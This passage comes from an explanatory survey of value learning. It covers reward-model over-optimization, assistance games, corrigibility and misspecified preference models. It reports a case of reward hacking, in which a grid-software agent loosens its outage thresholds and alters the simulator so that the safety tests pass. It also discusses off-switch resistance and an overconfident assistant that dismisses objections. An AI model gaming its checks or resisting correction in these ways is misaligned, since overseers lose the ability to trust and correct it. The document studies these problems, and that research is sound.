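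Scoring more options and picking the highest can lead to worse choices when the scoring errors differ in size, as they do when the recorded decisions cover some options well and others hardly at all. Suppose 900 familiar options have a true utility of 0 and scoring errors of size 0.1, while 100 unusual ones have a true utility of −1 and errors of size 1. A system that scores nine familiar options and one unusual one picks the unusual one about one time in eight. A system that scores all 1,000 nearly always picks an unusual one, because the highest unusual score is about 1.5 and the highest familiar score is only about 0.3. The average utility of the chosen option falls from −0.13 to about −1, compared with −0.1 for picking at random.

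A cautious system could subtract twice each score's typical error before choosing. The best unusual option then drops to about −0.5 and the best familiar one to 0.1, so the system usually picks a familiar one. But this works only if the system can identify which of its estimates are poor.

### Over-optimization of reward models

Researchers call this problem *over-optimization* when it occurs in reward models. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, had a language model write n answers to each prompt, and kept the answer that the smaller model scored highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the kept answer rose and then fell.

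They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. The gain in true score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants to fit (this β is not the rationality parameter). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Independent bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall, since they only shrink the gain, so some of the errors must have been more extreme or systematic.

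Gao and colleagues found that small reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted a similar curve to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the problem to limited coverage, because optimization leads to styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the comparisons. For example, a reward model may learn that raters prefer longer answers, then have to score answers longer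 than any the raters saw. Preference data also usually come from a different policy than the one being trained, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls a major bottleneck.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. With M comparisons and an allowed divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

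√(the smaller of ln M and K).

Optimizing harder helps if K is smaller than ln M. Otherwise, only more comparisons help, and optimizing harder risks making things worse. The reasoning resembles that of the 1,000-option example. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others, so a system can at most find the best of those 2M. The best of n draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of ln n. In this theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by about 37%, if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

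The experiments covered the same range, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, and about 95% when noise reversed a third of the labels. Assuming that the peak gain grows in proportion to M explained at most 57%. But assuming that it grows with ln M, without the square root, fitted almost as well as the formula, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Nobody has tested the formula on human judgments, which may contain shared biases that more comparisons would not remove.

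A bad answer to a prompt usually does little harm, but a system that chooses among outcomes in the world can do more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These steps require competence that an agent acting at random would lack.

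There is a proven lower limit on the information about people's preferences that a safe reward function must contain. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a given outcome is achievable, because the system needs a safe alternative whenever its first choice is impossible. If optimizing an arbitrary reward would score 0.01, safety requires 0.5, and any given outcome is achievable one time in a million, the limit is 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so learning this much would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

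The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is very pessimistic, because someone who hates one blackout will hate most others. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share the same value and argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. They prove that a limited amount of optimization can do better than none, even with a very poor reward function.

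### Predicting behaviour under changed conditions

Acting on an estimate often changes the conditions under which people choose. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent's past behaviour reveals about how it will behave under new conditions, even when the observer already knows its goal. Their example is a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work among its current patients and always picks the one it expects to work better.

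Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for two types and treatment B for three, so the AI picks B. Then a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The AI may now believe that B will work for four types and A for one, or that A will work for four and B for two. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, because it has data on how A works in people whose blood pressure was already good, but not on how A would work in the others once a drug had improved theirs.

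Past behaviour is sometimes enough to predict what the AI would choose after the change. If nine patients in ten already had good blood pressure, and B always worked for them while A never did, the AI would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a choice, and show that observations from several environments can narrow the range further. But if the observer knows only that something will change, not how, no past behaviour rules out any choice.

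The theorems describe an ideal AI whose success the observer can measure. The limits also apply to people, because an observer of people usually knows less. She has to infer both what they want and what they believe, and some of their choices are mistakes. The guarantees apply to people only with extra assumptions. In the example, the AI's behaviour shows that it can't expect A to beat B by more than 40 percentage points after the change. If the AI pursues its own idea of success, which agrees with at least 90% of the measured successes, Bellot and colleagues can only guarantee a limit of 64 points. Without any assumption about how the AI's idea of success relates to the measured one, the limit is 100 points, which excludes nothing. One advantage of studying people is that we can ask them what they think the drug will do.

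### When person and system describe the situation differently

A person may also use different concepts from the system that observes her. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who waits to cross a road while standing in a bike lane without realizing it. An observer who assumes she knows it is a bike lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

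In one example, a woman prefers the coffee at a bakery in a closed courtyard. She could get there through a building with an unlocked door, but she thinks of all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. A system that assumes she knows about the door will infer that she prefers fast food and may start ordering it for her. If the system recognized her mistake, it would tell her about the door.

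Rane and colleagues turned this into three mazes. The walker could reach her favourite goal without using such a passage in only one of them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assigned a high probability to her preferring the other goal, because she went there two times out of three. A model that inferred her preferences and her understanding of the maze together correctly identified her favourite. The judgments of 100 participants were much closer to the joint model's than to the standard model's.

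The paper also gives a worst-case limit on how much reward a system could lose by ignoring such a mismatch. The limit is proportional to the difference between the real environment and the person's picture of it, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This multiplier is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal in long-term plans. The joint model's task was easy, however, because it had to consider only two ways of seeing the maze, while a real assistant would first have to come up with the right one.

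### When a learned reward transfers

With unlimited data, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward function. Villin and colleagues extend this result to a limited number of demonstrations. They show that the loss from using a learned reward depends on how uncertain the estimate is and on whether the best behaviour in the new environment depends on the uncertain parts. For example, even a large error about icy roads does no harm in a desert, because the best behaviour there does not depend on icy roads.

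Their algorithm goes through every environment in turn before it starts choosing among them, because its early estimates are too poor to show which would be informative. After n rounds of demonstrations, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. If the expert doesn't choose as the model assumes, a further loss remains, in proportion to how far she falls short. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the algorithm already knows, so it doesn't cover the mismatch in the bakery example.

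Checking a reward can take less work than learning it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short set of questions, like a driving test, that shows whether a robot's behaviour would be optimal by a person's standards. They prove that, under certain conditions, watching the robot in two specially designed environments is enough to verify this for an infinite family of environments.

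The exact test works only if the robot acts rationally on a reward function built from the same features as the person's, and pursues the same reward in the test as elsewhere. The tester must also know her own reward function to design the test, but someone who could write it down would have little need for value learning. Brown and colleagues offer approximate tests for people who can't.

### Keeping the uncertainty and asking

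Defenders of value learning reply that a system should never treat its estimate as the final word. The uncertainty in Russell's proposal gives the machine a reason to ask and to avoid drastic steps. *Assistance games* turn this idea into mathematics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, building on earlier work on assistants with hidden goals. A person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Each round has three steps:

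1. The person acts, knowing what she wants.
2. The assistant sees her action, updates its estimate of what she wants, and acts.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on both actions and on what she wants.

Suppose the commuter hasn't cycled all winter, and her assistant estimates a 70% chance that she wants to sell her bicycle. Selling it is worth 10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't. Leaving it in the shed is worth 0. Asking her first subtracts 1, because it interrupts her.

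| What the assistant does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Sells the bicycle | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Leaves it in the shed | 0 |
| Asks, and sells only if she agrees | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |

An assistant that treated its best guess as fact would sell, and would be wrong three times in ten. With these numbers, asking is best whenever the probability is between 10% and 95%. If the loss from a mistaken sale were 200 instead of 20, the upper limit would be 99.5%. The assistant therefore becomes more cautious as the possible harm grows, without needing a separate rule. The calculation assumes that she answers correctly, which is reasonable for a question about a bicycle but less so when she has no settled view.

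Russell uses the same reasoning to solve the problem of a robot that disables its off-switch to fetch coffee. If the commuter reaches for the switch while the assistant is listing her bicycle for sale, she probably wants to keep the bicycle. Stopping is then worth 0 and carrying on is worth −20, so the assistant has a reason to let her switch it off.

This protection can fail if the assistant starts out too confident. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes she wants. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows one at the side or on top. She places hers at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have made the same move half the time, so her move only doubles the odds it gives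 to the right shape.

If the robot gave the right shape a 30% chance before her move, the move raises that to 46%, and the robot still completes the wrong shape. A block on top would also have led to the wrong shape, so no move of hers could have corrected the robot. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

The paper proposes a robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it. If she places her block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first shape, because she would have placed it on top to signal the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy for a class of games like this one. They argue that the robot would respond more readily even to the actions of a person who wasn't trying to signal, although she could mislead it.

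### Larger assistance games

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Assistants trained with standard reinforcement learning mostly learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks they placed were wrong and reduced their reward. The researchers' algorithm instead trains a network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, then uses these predictions to search for helpful actions.

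In simulations, the assistant built about a quarter of each house, compared with 3% for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and saved the player roughly 65 of 245 actions. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. When a player removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

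This assistant's model of human behaviour combined data from only 18 building sessions by five people with a search for moves that would complete the house. That is encouraging for learning from few decisions, but a house plan is much simpler than most human values, and the training houses also gave the assistant a good prior over plans. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game.

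They also sketch a version for chatbots. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the task was done. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain nothing by fooling the user. But the judge's standard of success would replace the user's, so the assistant would learn any mistakes in it.

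Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how well a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. If the person has ten possible preferences, and the person and the assistant each have ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The researchers' algorithms run in reasonable time and eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Particular games can be much easier, as the block-building example shows. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the assistant is assumed to see the reward after each one. A real assistant would have to infer the reward from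 the person's reaction.

### Values the system never considered

Uncertainty protects people only if the system gives their true values some probability. Under the usual rule for updating beliefs, a possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the true values start at zero, more evidence can make the system certain of the wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant considers only two hypotheses about a person, that she picks A 90% of the time or that she picks it 20% of the time, and starts out giving them equal probability. She actually picks A 60% of the time. After 100 choices, 60 of them for A, the odds are about 1,200 to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis. The assistant is now more than 99.9% sure that she picks A 90% of the time, despite her record, so it calculates that it has almost nothing left to learn by asking her. If she objects to its next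 action, it will tend to treat the objection as one of her errors.

One reply is to consider a much wider range of values. A wider range is more likely to include the right ones, but the assistant would have to ask more questions. Another is to train several reward models and act only where they agree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes such ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. But models trained on the same comparisons may all be wrong about cases missing from those comparisons.

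Marklund and colleagues suggest that the system should keep learning while it acts. Their theorem applies to a reward function that developers fix in advance. Such a function has to cover every outcome the system might bring about, while a system that keeps learning needs to know only about the outcomes that come up. They present this as a direction for research and haven't shown when it would prevent a catastrophe.

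A system could also reserve some probability for "none of these hypotheses" and hand the decision back when they all fit badly. That would work for the person who picks A 60% of the time, but not for a value that has never affected a recorded choice. If the commuter's bicycle belonged to her late father, her travel records might not show it. An assistant that considers only how much she likes cycling might ask before selling the bicycle, but would have no reason to ask before replacing the old frame with a better one.
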